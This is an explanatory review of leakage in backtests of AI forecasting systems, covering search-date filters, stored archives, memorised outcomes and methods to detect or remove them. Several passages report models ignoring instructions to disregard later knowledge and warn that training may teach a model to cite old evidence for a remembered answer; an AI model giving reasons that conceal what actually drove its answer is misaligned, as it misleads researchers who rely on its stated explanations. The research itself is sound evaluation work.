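They took 393 resolved questions from Metaculus tournaments and set the as-of date to the day each question opened. A language model wrote 10 to 20 searches per question. Google returned 38,879 pages with its "before:" filter on, about 100 per question. A parallel run on DuckDuckGo returned 34,454 pages for 389 of the questions. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b then read each page, together with the question and its true answer, and gave it a leakage score from 0 (no later information relevant to the question) to 4 (the answer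 itself).

| Share of questions with at least one page scored | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or more: later information on the topic, but no help with the answer | 98.5% | 98.2% |
| 2 or more: a weak hint | 94.1% | 96.1% |
| 3 or more: strong evidence, or the answer to part of the question | 71.0% | 81.2% |
| 4: the answer itself | 41.0% | 54.8% |

About a third of all pages contained some later information. The share was about 46% for questions from 2021 and 27% for those from 2025, as one would expect if pages accumulate updates over time.

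The figures in the table depend heavily on how many pages a system reads. If one page in a hundred gives away the answer, and such pages turn up at random, a system has a 10% chance of finding at least one if it reads ten pages and a 63% chance if it reads 100. Many forecasting bots would find fewer leaks than the audit did because they read fewer pages.

The judge's mistakes accumulate in the same way. Two people checked its work on 134 pages, and its ratings matched theirs on 76%, with an F1 of 0.82 for pages that reveal the answer. But their sample included at least 19 pages at each level, while pages that reveal the answer are rare among real search results. False alarms therefore probably make up a larger share of the judge's verdicts in the full audit than in the sample, so the 41% may be too high. But the judge received only selected passages from long pages and may have missed leaks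 in the rest.

### How much the leaks help

El Lahib and colleagues then had the same model forecast 93 yes/no questions that opened in 2025, after its training cutoff. All 93 had at least one page that revealed the answer. The model's Brier score was 0.244 without any pages, 0.242 with only clean pages (about 74 per question), and 0.108 with only the pages scored 3 or 4 (about five per question).

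An improvement this large suggests that many of the flagged pages were real leaks. The evidence would be stronger if the judge and the forecaster had been different models, because a single model can misread a page the same way in both roles, as El Lahib and colleagues acknowledge.

But the difference of 0.134 between the clean and leaky pages is larger than the inflation in a typical backtest, because the researchers chose questions that had a leak and gave the forecaster only the leaky pages, without the dozens of clean ones that would normally surround them. If 41% of the questions in a backtest had this much inflation and the rest had none, the average would be 0.055. That would still be enough to hide the 0.054 gap between the Center's bot and the crowd, which did better in Halawi's rerun.

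In *ForecastGym*, Tao, Li and Fan (2026) ran a more realistic comparison. In September 2026 they recorded search results for questions still open on two prediction markets. Once the answers were known, they repeated the searches for 60 of these questions, with and without a date filter set to the time of the last recording. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash made forecasts from the filtered results and from the live recording.

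| Search results | Answer nearly or fully given away, no filter | The same, with date filter | Brier score with date filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tavily | 87% | 60% | 0.137 |
| Exa | 90% | 92% | 0.080 |
| Serper (Google's results) | 73% | 43% | 0.194 |
| Tavily, recorded live | 10% | – | 0.224 |

The live recording can't contain later information, so its 10% rate shows how often the judge, another language model, raised a false alarm or flagged something already public. The filtered results were flagged much more often, and Exa's filter didn't help at all. Only Tavily has a live score for comparison, which puts its inflation at 0.087. The questions were mostly about sports and culture, and the as-of dates fell shortly before the events. A match preview can become a match report overnight, so these figures may not apply to subjects that change more slowly. But they show that later information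 can leak in even when the as-of date is only a few weeks old.

### What gets past the filter

El Lahib and colleagues describe four ways that a search result with an early date can contain later information. Two of them occurred with the same question, opened in November 2021, about whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental ballistic missile before 2024.

The simplest reason is that editors can update a page without changing its date. In one case, a date filter let through a database of missile tests that a think tank first published in 2017. The page still had its original date, but its editors had kept adding launches, up to 2023.

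The filter also returned a 2016 article that the website showed beside a box of related articles, one of which reported a launch in December 2023. The 2016 article's own text contained nothing from after the as-of date. Checking when the author last edited it would not have caught the leak, because the website fills the box automatically.

Sometimes a page's date is wrong. For a question from November 2021 about whether another country would join NATO before 2024, the search returned a page marked as last updated in 2020 that mentioned Finland joining in 2023. Comparing each page's update date with the as-of date would not have excluded it.

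Many web pages have no date. Tao, Li and Fan found dates on only 37% of the documents they collected. Dropping undated pages loses most of what a forecaster could legitimately have read, but keeping them can let in pages published after the cutoff. Exa's filter removed every result that Exa dated after the cutoff, but 61% of the results it returned were undated.

The fourth way a page can leak the outcome is by omission. One question from October 2021 asked whether the United States and Iran would be at war by 2024. The search returned a CNN timeline of conflict between the two countries from 1951 to 2025 that listed no war. A reader can infer that the answer is "no", although no sentence on the page states it. This kind of leak is hard to remove because the page has no sentence about the outcome for a program to delete. El Lahib and colleagues never scored such omissions above 3, since a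 timeline can leave things out for other reasons.

### Old pages in today's order

Today's search rankings can leak the outcome even if nobody has edited the pages since publication. In a search for "wuhan" limited to pages from before December 2019, a search engine that has learned from years of pandemic news may rank an old article about the city's virus laboratory above one about its car factories. A search for "jan 6" limited to pages from 2020 may favour those on how Congress counts electoral votes, because a mob attacked the Capitol during the count on 6 January 2021.

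Later events change the order of search results partly because of links. A reader of *AI forecasting bots incoming* on the Effective Altruism Forum pointed out that if Israel invaded Lebanon, new articles would link to old ones that had speculated about an invasion, which would raise the old ones in the rankings. Branwen made the same argument about an attack on Iran and added that many articles arguing the opposite would quietly disappear. A forecaster who searches later then finds mostly articles by people who were right, even with perfect copies of the surviving pages.

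These critics did not measure the effect, but El Lahib and colleagues' experiment suggests that it may be small in some settings. The experiment's clean pages came from today's Google, so they carried any bias in its ranking, yet the model forecast hardly any better with them than with no pages. If the ranking had strongly favoured articles that turned out to be right, the pages should have helped. However, the model received about 74 pages per question, and the order of results matters much less with that many pages than for a bot that reads only the first five.

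### Checking the results again

One fix is to keep the live search but have a second model read every result and discard those with later information. *OracleProto* (2026), a benchmark that works this way, reports an audit of 10,000 randomly sampled results that had passed its filter, of which 137 (1.37%) still stated a fact from after the as-of date. The language model GPT-6.1 Sol found these leaks. People confirmed all 137 and found no others in 1,000 of the results the model had cleared, so the model probably missed few.

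At a rate of 1.37%, a system that reads 20 results per question would encounter at least one leak in about 24% of questions if leaks were spread at random. The real share is probably lower because leaks tend to cluster on the same questions. Many leaks will also be harmless, since the audit counted any later fact, whether or not it helped with the answer.

This kind of filter can also remove too much. The one in *OracleProto* drops scheduled events and speculation about the period after the as-of date, although forecasters could have read both at the time. For example, a 2023 article that gives the date of the next election is legitimate evidence in a backtest set in 2023, and removing it may unfairly lower a system's score. The filter also can't correct the search ranking, because it only checks pages that today's search engine has already chosen.

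### Saving the web in advance

A more thorough fix is to save the pages before the outcome is known. *Backtesting with LLMs* describes how FutureSearch does this. While a question is open, FutureSearch's research programs collect 10,000 to 20,000 web pages on the subject. Once the question has resolved, the forecasting system searches this snapshot without internet access. The first set, *Bench to the Future*, dates from spring 2025 and contains about 150 questions and 1.5 million pages. FutureSearch has since built a second with 1,500 questions and about 15 million pages.

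*Bench to the Future* returned only stored copies of web pages, which nobody could edit or put new headlines beside. But it used live Google searches to rank the results, so later information could still leak through the ranking. According to El Lahib and colleagues, FutureSearch acknowledged that using live searches could introduce bias.

*FutureSim* (Goel, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) avoids live search ranking by turning web search off and using a stored collection of 7.36 million news articles from 141 sources, published between January 2023 and March 2026. As the test moves forward through simulated time, the system can open only articles published by the current simulated date. The researchers still have to trust the publication dates, and any changes made to an article between its publication and the day it was copied would appear in the stored copy.

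A fixed collection is also narrower than the web because, as *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) points out, a system can research only what the benchmark's creators chose to collect. That paper introduces FABench, a set of 287 questions for which systems can search both an archive and the live web, each limited to material published before the as-of date. This makes the research more realistic, but later information can still get in through the live web if the date limit fails, and limits based on publication dates did fail in the audit of Google and DuckDuckGo.

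Tao, Li and Fan saved search results instead of building a library. Every two days, they sent searches about their 150 open questions to four commercial search services and stored the results, 131,542 in all. The searches cost about $130. Everything a service returned was available on the day of the search, whatever date the page carries, and the stored results also preserve which pages the service chose. This prevents leaks from page updates, wrong dates and search ranking.

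The drawback is that the system under test can't search for itself. It reads the results of searches that another model planned, so the benchmark tests only how well it uses evidence. The choice of evidence matters too. Gemini 3.8 Flash's Brier score varied by up to 0.043 depending on which service's results it used for the same questions, while the scores of the four main models varied by 0.027 when they all used the same results. Anyone who wants to test a new way of searching has to start again with open questions and wait for them to resolve.

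### Replaying prediction markets

*Hindcast* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2026) avoids the wait by using monthly copies of Reddit, a large discussion site, that a public project had already been storing. It draws on about 221,000 posts and 18.1 million comments, written in 20 forums between January 2024 and January 2026. Later edits and deletions don't change the copies. Each post and comment has an exact time of writing, and the database returns only those written before the as-of date. The search ranks posts by how close their meaning is to the query, so later links and clicks don't affect the order.

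Voting scores remain a small source of possible leakage. The researchers removed clutter by dropping everything with a score below 5. People vote after a post appears, so some posts from just before the as-of date may have met that threshold because later events had proved them right.

The questions are 216 Polymarket bets, of which 106 resolved "yes" and 110 "no". For most of them, the as-of date is 31 January 2026, when the archive ends. For the rest, it is the day before the market closed. Ye, Dineen and colleagues tested nine freely available models, all older than the test period, with and without the archive. They reasoned that if search had seemed to help forecasters in earlier studies only because it leaked later information, the benefit should vanish with the archive.

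Eight of the nine models still had better Brier scores with the archive. Qwen3-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, had the largest relative gain, improving from 0.234 to 0.179. The ninth, a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, worsened from 0.256 to 0.318.

The archive helped most with sports, awards and commodity prices, which Reddit users discuss in concrete detail. It did the most harm on entertainment, where nearly all the questions were about whether a particular song would top the American charts that week. Most songs don't, and without the archive the models usually answered "no". With it, they treated fans' excited posts as evidence for "yes".

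The benefit is hard to interpret because of how the researchers chose the questions. They wanted markets that Reddit had discussed, so they had a language model search the archive and score how strongly the posts supported the *actual* outcome, and they kept only markets that scored highly. Like the filter in *PROPHET*, this favours questions without surprising outcomes. *Hindcast* largely prevents leakage through search, but its choice of questions introduces another leak, which must account for some of the archive's apparent value. Its evidence of harm is more trustworthy, because the models misread the fans' posts even though the selection favoured questions on which the archive supported the correct answer.

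## What does a model remember from training, and can it be told to ignore it?

A stored archive keeps later information out of a backtest's search results, but the model that reads them may have learned the outcome in training. Researchers can't simply delete this knowledge, because it is spread across the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. They can test the model only on events that happened after its training data ends, or try to make it ignore what it learned.

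### How an outcome gets into the weights

A language model learns by predicting the next word in its training text, so it picks up what tends to follow what. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) describes how this happens with share prices. A company announces a loan, and later articles report that its shares jumped. A model trained on both learns that the jump followed the announcement. If a researcher later shows it only the announcement and asks for a forecast, the model may recall the jump rather than predict it.

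*A Test of Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, a 2026 slide deck on the same research, gives an extreme example. The researchers asked a model, with no other information, whether Kodak's closing share price went up or down on 29 July 2020. The model gave "up" a probability of about 99.99%. Kodak's shares had soared that day after news of a government loan.

The researchers used the model's confidence in such answers as a measure of memory. According to *Discussion*, a commentator's slides on the research, the model's forecasts from stock news predicted returns better where this confidence was higher. When confidence was one standard deviation higher, the link between forecasts and returns was about 32% stronger. After the training cutoff, confidence made no significant difference, as one would expect if memory had caused the earlier effect.

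Information about later outcomes can leak into a model trained only on old text if someone chose the text with hindsight. Sarkar and Vafa (2024), in *Lookahead Bias in Pretrained Language Models*, give the example of a collection of financial news that covers only companies that later survived.

### Why a stated cutoff is no guarantee

Developers publish training cutoffs to tell users when a model's answers may be out of date, not to help researchers separate events the model knows about from those it doesn't. Paleka and colleagues warn that the date may apply only to pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns from general text. Developers then tune the model on newer material, such as people's ratings of its answers. Some companies, including the French developer Mistral, don't state a cutoff.

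The August 2024 version of GPT-4o had a stated cutoff of October 2023. When Paleka and colleagues asked it when Joe Biden met Xi Jinping in 2023, it answered that there was no public record of a meeting. They then added a system prompt, an instruction that comes before the user's question, giving the model's cutoff as November 2023. The model then correctly answered that the two presidents had met in San Francisco on 15 November, although the meeting had become official only on 8 November, after the original stated cutoff.

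The model may have made a lucky guess. Paleka and colleagues acknowledge that newspapers were already discussing a November visit in early October, and that the model could have picked the most likely date. But the example shows that a model's stated cutoff is poor evidence of its actual cutoff, since a single line of instructions changed the answer.

System prompts can also leak events from after a model's training cutoff. The prompt for Anthropic's Claude website reportedly stated that Donald Trump had been inaugurated on 20 January 2025, although the model's stated cutoff was November 2024.

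It is safest to test a model only on questions resolved after its release date, because training can't include events that happen after it ends. This works as long as the developer doesn't change the weights or the system prompt under the same model name. Paleka and colleagues also consider starting a few months after the stated training cutoff, but developers now release models so soon after the cutoff that this may amount to waiting for the release. Either way, few resolved questions are available for testing a new model, so researchers keep looking for ways to use older questions.

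### Catching a model with later knowledge

Sarkar and Vafa tested for memory by checking whether a model's answers mentioned events that nobody could have predicted. They gave Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023, transcripts of companies' calls with investors from September to November 2019, and asked what risks each company faced in 2020. The term "COVID-19", which did not exist when the calls took place, appeared in 6.8% of the answers. References to a pandemic or disease outbreak were 3.6 times more common in answers about 2020 than in answers about 2019.

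Given the candidates' biographies, the model also correctly named the winners of close elections to the US House of Representatives 70 to 80% of the time, even when the margin was between 0.5% and 2%. Social scientists usually treat such elections as unpredictable.

These tests can reveal a leak but can't rule one out. Llama 2's answer about the video-call company Zoom mentioned a shift to remote work, which an analyst could have foreseen in 2019. It also mentioned the COVID-19 pandemic. If it had mentioned only remote work, nobody could have told whether that came from memory.

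Telling the model not to use later information did not solve the problem, and neither did hiding names and dates. With the name removed, a language model could still identify the company from 70% of the call excerpts. With the dates removed, the year it inferred still had a correlation of 0.79 with the actual year.

Models also remember official statistics. *Fake Date Tests* (Eliseev and Seleznev, 2026), a Bank of Russia working paper, cites several studies of this. Lopez-Lira and colleagues (2025) developed tests of whether models can recall economic and financial figures for specific dates. Crane and colleagues (2025) found that models asked about American GDP growth return a mixture of first estimates and later revisions. A model like that could supply the revised British growth figure from memory, even if a researcher had kept it out of the table.

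Eliseev and Seleznev's test compares two nearly identical prompts. Both give the model the current American interest rate, GDP growth and inflation, ask for a forecast one year ahead, and forbid any other knowledge from after a certain day, such as 15 May 2002. One prompt correctly dates the figures to 15 May 2005, and the other falsely dates them to February 2030. A model that followed the instruction would have the same information from both prompts, so its forecasts should be the same. If they differ, the real date has probably led the model to use knowledge it was told to ignore.

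They ran this test for 80 dates between 2005 and 2025, with 100 forecasts for each version of the prompt, on three freely available models: Kimi-K2, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3.1. All three models failed, because their forecasts for every variable differed between versions of the prompt by more than chance could explain.

The differences were especially large around the financial crisis and the pandemic. The figures for November 2008 were 0.8% growth, 3.7% inflation and a 1% interest rate. When given the real date, the models mostly read these figures as the start of a recession, and they forecast lower growth, inflation and interest rates than with the fake date. They treated inflation as the greater danger when given the fake date. DeepSeek's explanations often contained nothing suspicious, and the difference was visible only when the results for the two dates were compared.

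This shows that the models disobeyed the instruction, but not that they used the outcome. Anyone forecasting in November 2008 knew about the financial crisis, and the test forbade this knowledge only because it banned information from the previous three years. In the answers they read, Eliseev and Seleznev found few direct references to anything after the forecast date. They also ran a second test that allowed knowledge up to that date, and all three models failed it too. But the differences in that test may be partly legitimate, since a forecaster in May 2021 should know about the pandemic.

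The year 2030 itself might also have affected the forecasts. To check this, Eliseev and Seleznev tried other fake dates up to 2035. With some exceptions, the forecasts changed much less from one fake date to another than they did between the real and fake dates.

### Telling the model what day it is

Many researchers try to prevent training leakage by telling the model to reason as of an earlier date. *ExAnte* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) measured how well this works for GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all from 2024.

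Liu, Wei and colleagues asked models to predict the share prices of seven large American technology companies a year ahead. They counted only the prices that a model could recall when asked directly (79% of them for GPT-4o), and treated a prediction within 3% of the real price as a leak. In another task, they asked for the exact date of an unforeseeable event, such as the wreck of the cruise ship Costa Concordia, and told the models to pretend that it had not happened yet. The only acceptable response was to decline. The models also had to list notable computer science papers published before a given day.

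Liu, Wei and colleagues compared five ways of prompting a model, and the table shows the percentage of answers that leaked for three of them. The first only states the pretended date, the second also forbids using later information, and the third has the model check its answer and redo it if necessary.

| Task and model | Date only | Later information forbidden | Model checks itself |
|---|---|---|---|
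| Share prices, GPT-4o | 87 | 7 | 5 |
| Share prices, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 87 | 44 | 26 |
| Share prices, Gemini 1.5 Pro | 36 | 6 | 7 |
| Events one week ahead, GPT-4o | 67 | 38 | 34 |
| Events one week ahead, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60 | 27 | 3 |
| Events one week ahead, Gemini 1.5 Pro | 97 | 98 | 20 |
| Papers, GPT-4o | 82 | 86 | 81 |
| Papers, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 66 | 81 | 40 |
| Papers, Gemini 1.5 Pro | 78 | 77 | 39 |

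A fourth task was to state facts about a topic as of an earlier year. Between 10% and 23% of answers leaked later information, and the wording of the prompt made little difference.

GPT-4o's improvement on share prices is less impressive because its predictions moved much further from those of human analysts. The average difference rose from 72 to 491 when the model was told not to use later information. None of these shares cost more than $500 at the time, so some of the predictions must have been absurd. A backtest is also useless if the model avoids leakage by answering badly.

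Leaks were also more common when the event was closer to the pretended date. GPT-4o leaked 67% of events a week after that date, 34% of those a month after and 12% of those a year after. This is a problem for backtests, which often set the as-of date shortly before the outcome.

Better prompts help somewhat. *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) found that telling a model to ignore what it remembers has both potential and limits. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (2026) added a recall step before the answer, which worked better than asking directly or asking for step-by-step reasoning. The improvement was largest when the knowledge to be ignored was a cause of the answer rather than the answer itself. For example, a model forecasting airline shares as of December 2019 has to ignore the pandemic as well as the later share prices.

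### Checking each reason for a forecast

Researchers can check the reasons a model gives instead of relying on it to follow instructions. In *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026) split a model's explanation into separate factual claims and find the earliest date each was publicly known. A claim leaks if that date is later than the as-of date. They always treat definitions as safe and statements of the outcome as leaks, without searching for a date.

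One question, with an as-of date of 1 September 2018, was whether Elon Musk would be punished for a tweet about buying out Tesla. The model's explanation contained seven claims. Three described events in August, such as the tweet. Three were about a settlement with the financial regulator, which the model dated to late August but which happened on 29 September. The last was that Musk had to pay a $20 million fine.

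A leaked claim matters more if it changes the forecast, so Zhang and colleagues weight each claim by its *Shapley value*, a measure from game theory. They have the model forecast again from different subsets of the claims. A claim's Shapley value is how much adding it changes the forecast, averaged over all the orders in which the claims could be added. When there are many claims, they estimate this average from a sample of subsets.

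Suppose the model gives an event a 50% chance with no claims, 70% with claim A, 60% with claim B and 90% with both. Adding A raises the forecast by 20 points if it comes first and by 30 if it comes second, so its value is the average, 25 points. B's value, calculated the same way, is 15. The leakage rate is the leaked claims' share of the total value of all claims, with negative values counted as positive. If only A leaked, the rate is 25/40, or 62.5%. For the Musk question it was 46%, and the fine had more influence than any other claim.

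The same checks can remove leaked information from a forecast. In a system called TimeSPEC, the model searches with a date filter and drafts a forecast with reasons. A second step removes claims that contain leaked information. The model then searches for replacements, which go through the same check. The final forecast may use only the question and the claims that passed.

Zhang and colleagues tested this on 1,942 questions that had resolved before the training cutoffs of three models. The table gives the average leakage rate and the Brier score.

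| Method | Qwen3.5 | Kimi-K2.5 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Told the date | 5.2%, 0.195 | 2.7%, 0.132 | 1.0%, 0.161 |
| Told the date, claims checked | 1.6%, 0.201 | 1.7%, 0.132 | 0.8%, 0.160 |
| Date-filtered search | 13.1%, 0.146 | 8.9%, 0.122 | 4.7%, 0.158 |
| TimeSPEC (search, claims checked) | 1.8%, 0.161 | 1.0%, 0.126 | 0.8%, 0.161 |

On 827 other questions, which resolved after the models' training cutoffs, the rate without search was at most 0.6%, so the method raises few false alarms. With date-filtered search, the rate was 17 to 19%. That must come from the search, because the models could not have learned those outcomes in training.

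The method's main weakness is that it checks only the reasons a model states. The model that makes the final forecast still has the outcome in its weights, and only an instruction keeps the model from using it. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the method blocks this knowledge but does not remove it. A low leakage rate therefore means that the explanation contains little leakage, but the outcome may still have influenced the forecast.

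In their court example, Joyce Hargress had appealed to a federal court after being refused disability benefits. Asked to forecast as of 29 December 2017, Qwen3.5 gave her a 0.00 probability of winning. All five of its reasons described the court's ruling against her, which came in February 2018. After the check removed them, the model gave new reasons, such as the court's habit of deferring to the officials who decide these claims, and raised its forecast to 0.15. The Brier score worsened from 0 to 0.0225, but someone could have given the new reasons in 2017.

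Even here, the model may not have remembered the ruling. It dated the decision to 11 January, more than six weeks too early, so it may have guessed the usual result of such appeals and invented the details. Zhang and colleagues call this an edge case for legal prediction. Across 100 court cases, checking the claims hardly changed the accuracy of forecasts made without search.

The results of their share-price test are harder to explain without memory. Qwen3.5 had to rank groups of five companies by their returns over the six months from 1 December 2019, a date before anyone had heard of COVID-19. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking, it scored 0.704 when told the date and 0.613 with TimeSPEC. Zhang and colleagues treat the lower score as what an honest analyst could have achieved. But in one group, TimeSPEC still ranked the vaccine maker Moderna first, citing its recovery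 in 2019. All the reasons given predated the forecast period, but a model trained on text about the pandemic can easily find earlier evidence to justify picking Moderna.

The check can also make forecasts worse than they need to be. A week before the basketball player Kevin Durant signed a contract worth about $41 million a year, TimeSPEC predicted $29.5 million. Another version of the forecast had cited the league's maximum salary of about $39.9 million for a player with Durant's experience, and that claim passed the check. An informed person could have come much closer without any leak, so we can't attribute all the accuracy lost after cleaning to leaks.

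### Training a model to respect the date

In *TEMPO*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) try to build the restriction into the model by training it to choose its evidence according to the as-of date. They argue that deleting facts would not work, because the same fact may be legitimate evidence for one as-of date and a leak for another.

Zhang and Stadie use reinforcement learning, in which the model gives several answers to the same question and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Accuracy counts toward the score only if no answer in the group contains a leaked claim. If any does, each answer scores e^(−0.5*n*), where *n* is its own number of leaked claims, which gives 1 for none, 0.61 for one and 0.37 for two. They chose this rule because a model could otherwise make up for a leak by being more accurate.

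TEMPO trained two Qwen models on share rankings, athletes' salaries and court cases. With an instruction alone, 2–13% of claims leaked, compared with 0.6–3.7% after training. Accuracy also rose in five of the six comparisons. TimeSPEC leaked less than TEMPO in five of the six, but a TEMPO model needs no searches or checks once it is trained.

Zhang and Stadie attribute the higher accuracy to better reasoning from legitimate evidence. But their training rewards correct answers about events whose outcomes the model may remember, as long as the evidence it cites is old enough. This could teach a model to start from the remembered outcome and then find evidence old enough to cite for it.

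On share rankings from after both models' cutoffs, the untrained models scored 0.476 and 0.497, no better than chance. On rankings from the start of the pandemic, the trained models scored 0.625 and 0.630. Zhang and Stadie take this difference as confirmation of genuine skill, but memory of the pandemic would produce it too. Running the trained models on the later rankings would be a much better test.

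### When one training question answers another

Training a model to forecast can create new leaks, because the training questions contain outcomes. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a model that learns who won an election and then gets a question about who will win the primaries. The winner of the election must have won a primary, so the second question no longer requires a forecast.

Training on the questions in date order prevents this, but the model then practises only short-range forecasting, because by the time it reaches a question from June it has learned the outcomes from May. Paleka and colleagues would like a way to penalise memorisation, so that a model learns to forecast without learning the outcomes.

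Events whose outcomes were in the model's original training data are also a problem, because the model can earn the reward by recalling those outcomes. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) suggests using events that models recall poorly, such as which of two items did better on some measure. It also suggests adding invented events with different outcomes, so that the model has to rely on the evidence it receives.

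Chandak and colleagues trained a forecasting model on questions from news up to April 2025 and tested it on questions from other news sources. This prevents the model from succeeding by learning one newspaper's habits, but it could still learn an outcome that several newspapers reported.

*AlphaBet* (2026) used 1,028 prediction-market events for training and 230 others for testing. Each event has several forecasts made on different dates, so splitting the data by event ensures that the model isn't tested on an event it was trained on. A training event can still reveal the outcome of a related test event, as with the election and the primaries.

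For comparison, *AlphaBet* trained a model on 52,183 questions written in the style of Chandak and colleagues, which resolved between August 2025 and February 2026. The documents for each question dated from more than 30 days before it resolved. This gives the model practice in forecasting at least a month ahead, but it restricts only the documents. If a question that resolved on 10 November comes up early in training, the model may still remember the answer when it reaches a question whose documents end on 5 November.

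*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) used each training question only once and treated the last 128 as a test, since the model had not seen them. This rules out memorised answers to the same questions, but questions seen earlier in training can still reveal the answers to later ones unless the questions are in date order.

That study also gave its models background summaries for each question, and another model wrote at least one of them after the deadline. According to a note added in October 2026, this isn't leakage. But the note's count covers only the 0.8% of summaries that contained the market's price at the time of the forecast, or something close to it. That price was public on the day, so including it isn't outcome leakage. It matters more whether the summaries reflect what happened later, which the 0.8% figure doesn't measure.

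It is easier to prevent leaks in a trained forecaster's final test than in its training. If every test question opens after the original model's release and after the last training question has resolved, neither stage of training can have revealed the answers. Leaks between training questions may still have taught the model bad habits, but these would lower its score on such a test.

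## Can the effect of leakage on a score be measured and corrected?

Researchers who can't wait for new questions to resolve usually check a backtest for training leakage by comparing the model's results on questions that resolved before and after its training cutoff. If it does much better on the earlier questions, they suspect that it remembered some of the answers. In *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time*, Roberts, Thakur and colleagues (2023) tried this on GPT models with programming and mathematics problems, and found that the models' success varied with a problem's release date and its popularity on the code-sharing site GitHub.

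The check is still common. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) found that models were 5 to 26 percentage points more accurate on forecasting questions that resolved before their cutoffs than on later ones, and attributed the difference to contamination. *Look-Ahead-Bench* (2026), which tests language models as investors, measures how far their returns exceed those from simply holding the shares. It treats a fall in this advantage from one period to the next as the main sign of lookahead bias.

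### Why the usual check fails

In *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, Zhang and Stadie ran the check on questions whose answers should not have been in the models' training data. They tested five flagship models on questions from ForecastBench, a public forecasting benchmark, using only those that resolved at least 30 days after each model's stated cutoff. They split each model's questions into an earlier and a later half and measured the model's improvement over the crowd in each half. Four of the five models did significantly better on the earlier half, by 0.044 to 0.061, so the usual check would have flagged them for leakage.

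Zhang and Stadie attribute these gaps to *recency*. Training data that end in December include that month's polls, which help a lot in forecasting a January election and much less in forecasting a July one. A model's forecasts therefore get worse for events further past the cutoff, even if it has memorized no outcomes. Using recent information is legitimate, but recency and leakage both depend on the cutoff date, so a comparison of scores before and after it mixes their effects.

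The gaps also depended on the length of the period the questions covered. When Zhang and Stadie used only questions from March to July 2026 for all five models, the gaps were between 0.001 and 0.017, and none was significant. They take this as evidence that the stated cutoffs are right, but the evidence is weak. GPT-5's stated cutoff is September 2024. If its training data ran into early 2025, any outcomes it memorized would date from long before March 2026, so leaving out the earlier questions would also have closed the gap.

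A model can also pass the check even if it trained on the test material. In *Test of Time*, Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025) had a language model write 1,643 multi-step questions from mathematics and physics papers. Eight models scored on average 2.2 percentage points higher on questions from papers that appeared after their cutoffs. When the researchers instead tested models on filling in words blanked out of abstracts from the same collection of papers, scores mostly fell after the cutoff.

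They also took 40 papers from the public training data of one open model and estimated which training documents had most influenced its answers. The source paper ranked first for 31 of the 40 fill-in-the-blank questions but for only 7 of the 40 rewritten ones. Training on a paper may not help a model answer the rewritten questions, in which case the scores aren't inflated. But level scores across publication dates don't prove this because, as the researchers acknowledge, later papers may have produced easier questions, and this could hide a leak.

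### What the scores leave open

Zhang and Stadie prove that the problem goes beyond this one check. Let *m* be a model's average Brier score on questions that resolved before its cutoff, and let *m*₀ be the score it would have got on them from legitimate information alone. The inflation is *B* = *m*₀ − *m*. A researcher can calculate *m* but not *m*₀. Zhang and Stadie assume only that leakage never makes the average score worse and that there is none after the cutoff. *B* can then have any value in this range:

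0 ≤ *B* ≤ 1 − *m*

To see why, suppose that the honest score was *m* + *t*(1 − *m*) for some number *t* from 0 to 1, which is a possible Brier score because it lies between *m* and 1. Leakage worth *t*(1 − *m*) would lower it to *m*, the score in the data, and leave the scores after the cutoff unchanged. Every value of *t* therefore fits the same forecasts and outcomes. *B* can't be negative, by assumption, and it can't exceed 1 − *m*, because no Brier score is worse than 1. More questions would give a more precise *m*, but they wouldn't help distinguish between values of *t*.

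If a model scores 0.15 in a backtest, for example, the inflation could be anything from 0 to 0.85. The upper end is absurd, since without leakage the model would have had to be certain and wrong about everything. If we assume that it would have done no worse without leakage than someone who always answers 50%, its score would have been at most 0.25, and the inflation at most 0.10. That assumption may be reasonable, but the scores provide no evidence for it.

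Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025), in *The Memorization Problem*, had already proved a related result for economic forecasts, that skill and memory can explain a model's forecasts equally well once it has trained on the outcomes. They told GPT-4o to ignore everything after 2010 and asked whether GDP growth in a given quarter exceeded 2.5%. It was right 98% of the time for quarters after 2010, but only 40% of the time for quarters after its real cutoff. They argue that even a drop in accuracy after 2010 would have proved little, because the model might have been imitating a less accurate forecaster. A model's failure to recall an outcome also proves little, since a different prompt might elicit it.

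Zhang and Stadie add recency to this argument and show how to work around the problem. Researchers can't determine *m*₀ from the scores, so they need another source of information about it.

### What a partial leak is worth

Zhang and Stadie also derive a formula for how much a leak improves the score on a single question. Let *H* be the honest forecast and *Y* the outcome (1 or 0). They assume that the leak moves the forecast a fraction *w* of the way from *H* to *Y*:

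*P* = (1 − *w*)*H* + *wY*

The remaining error is *P* − *Y* = (1 − *w*)(*H* − *Y*). Squaring this gives a Brier score of (1 − *w*)² times the honest one, (*H* − *Y*)². The leak therefore saves

(*H* − *Y*)² × [1 − (1 − *w*)²] = (*H* − *Y*)² × *w*(2 − *w*)

Suppose the honest forecast is 60% and the event happens.

| Fraction *w* | Forecast | Brier score | Share of the full gain |
|---|---|---|---|
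| 0 | 60% | 0.16 | 0% |
| 0.3 | 72% | 0.078 | 51% |
| 0.5 | 80% | 0.04 | 75% |
| 1 | 100% | 0 | 100% |

A leak that moves a forecast halfway to the correct answer gives three quarters of the benefit of knowing it, because the score squares the error and halving an error cuts its square to a quarter. In the invented forecasts for the British recession, the leaked table moved the system's forecast from 20% to 60%, halfway to 100%, and improved its score by 0.48, three quarters of the honest score of 0.64.

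The formula also implies that leakage improves the score most on questions with surprising outcomes. If an event happened, perfect memory of it lowers the Brier score for that question by 0.81 when the honest forecast was 10%, but by only 0.0025 when it was 95%. The share of questions that leaked is therefore a poor guide to how much leakage improves the overall score, which depends on whether the model remembered the surprising outcomes.

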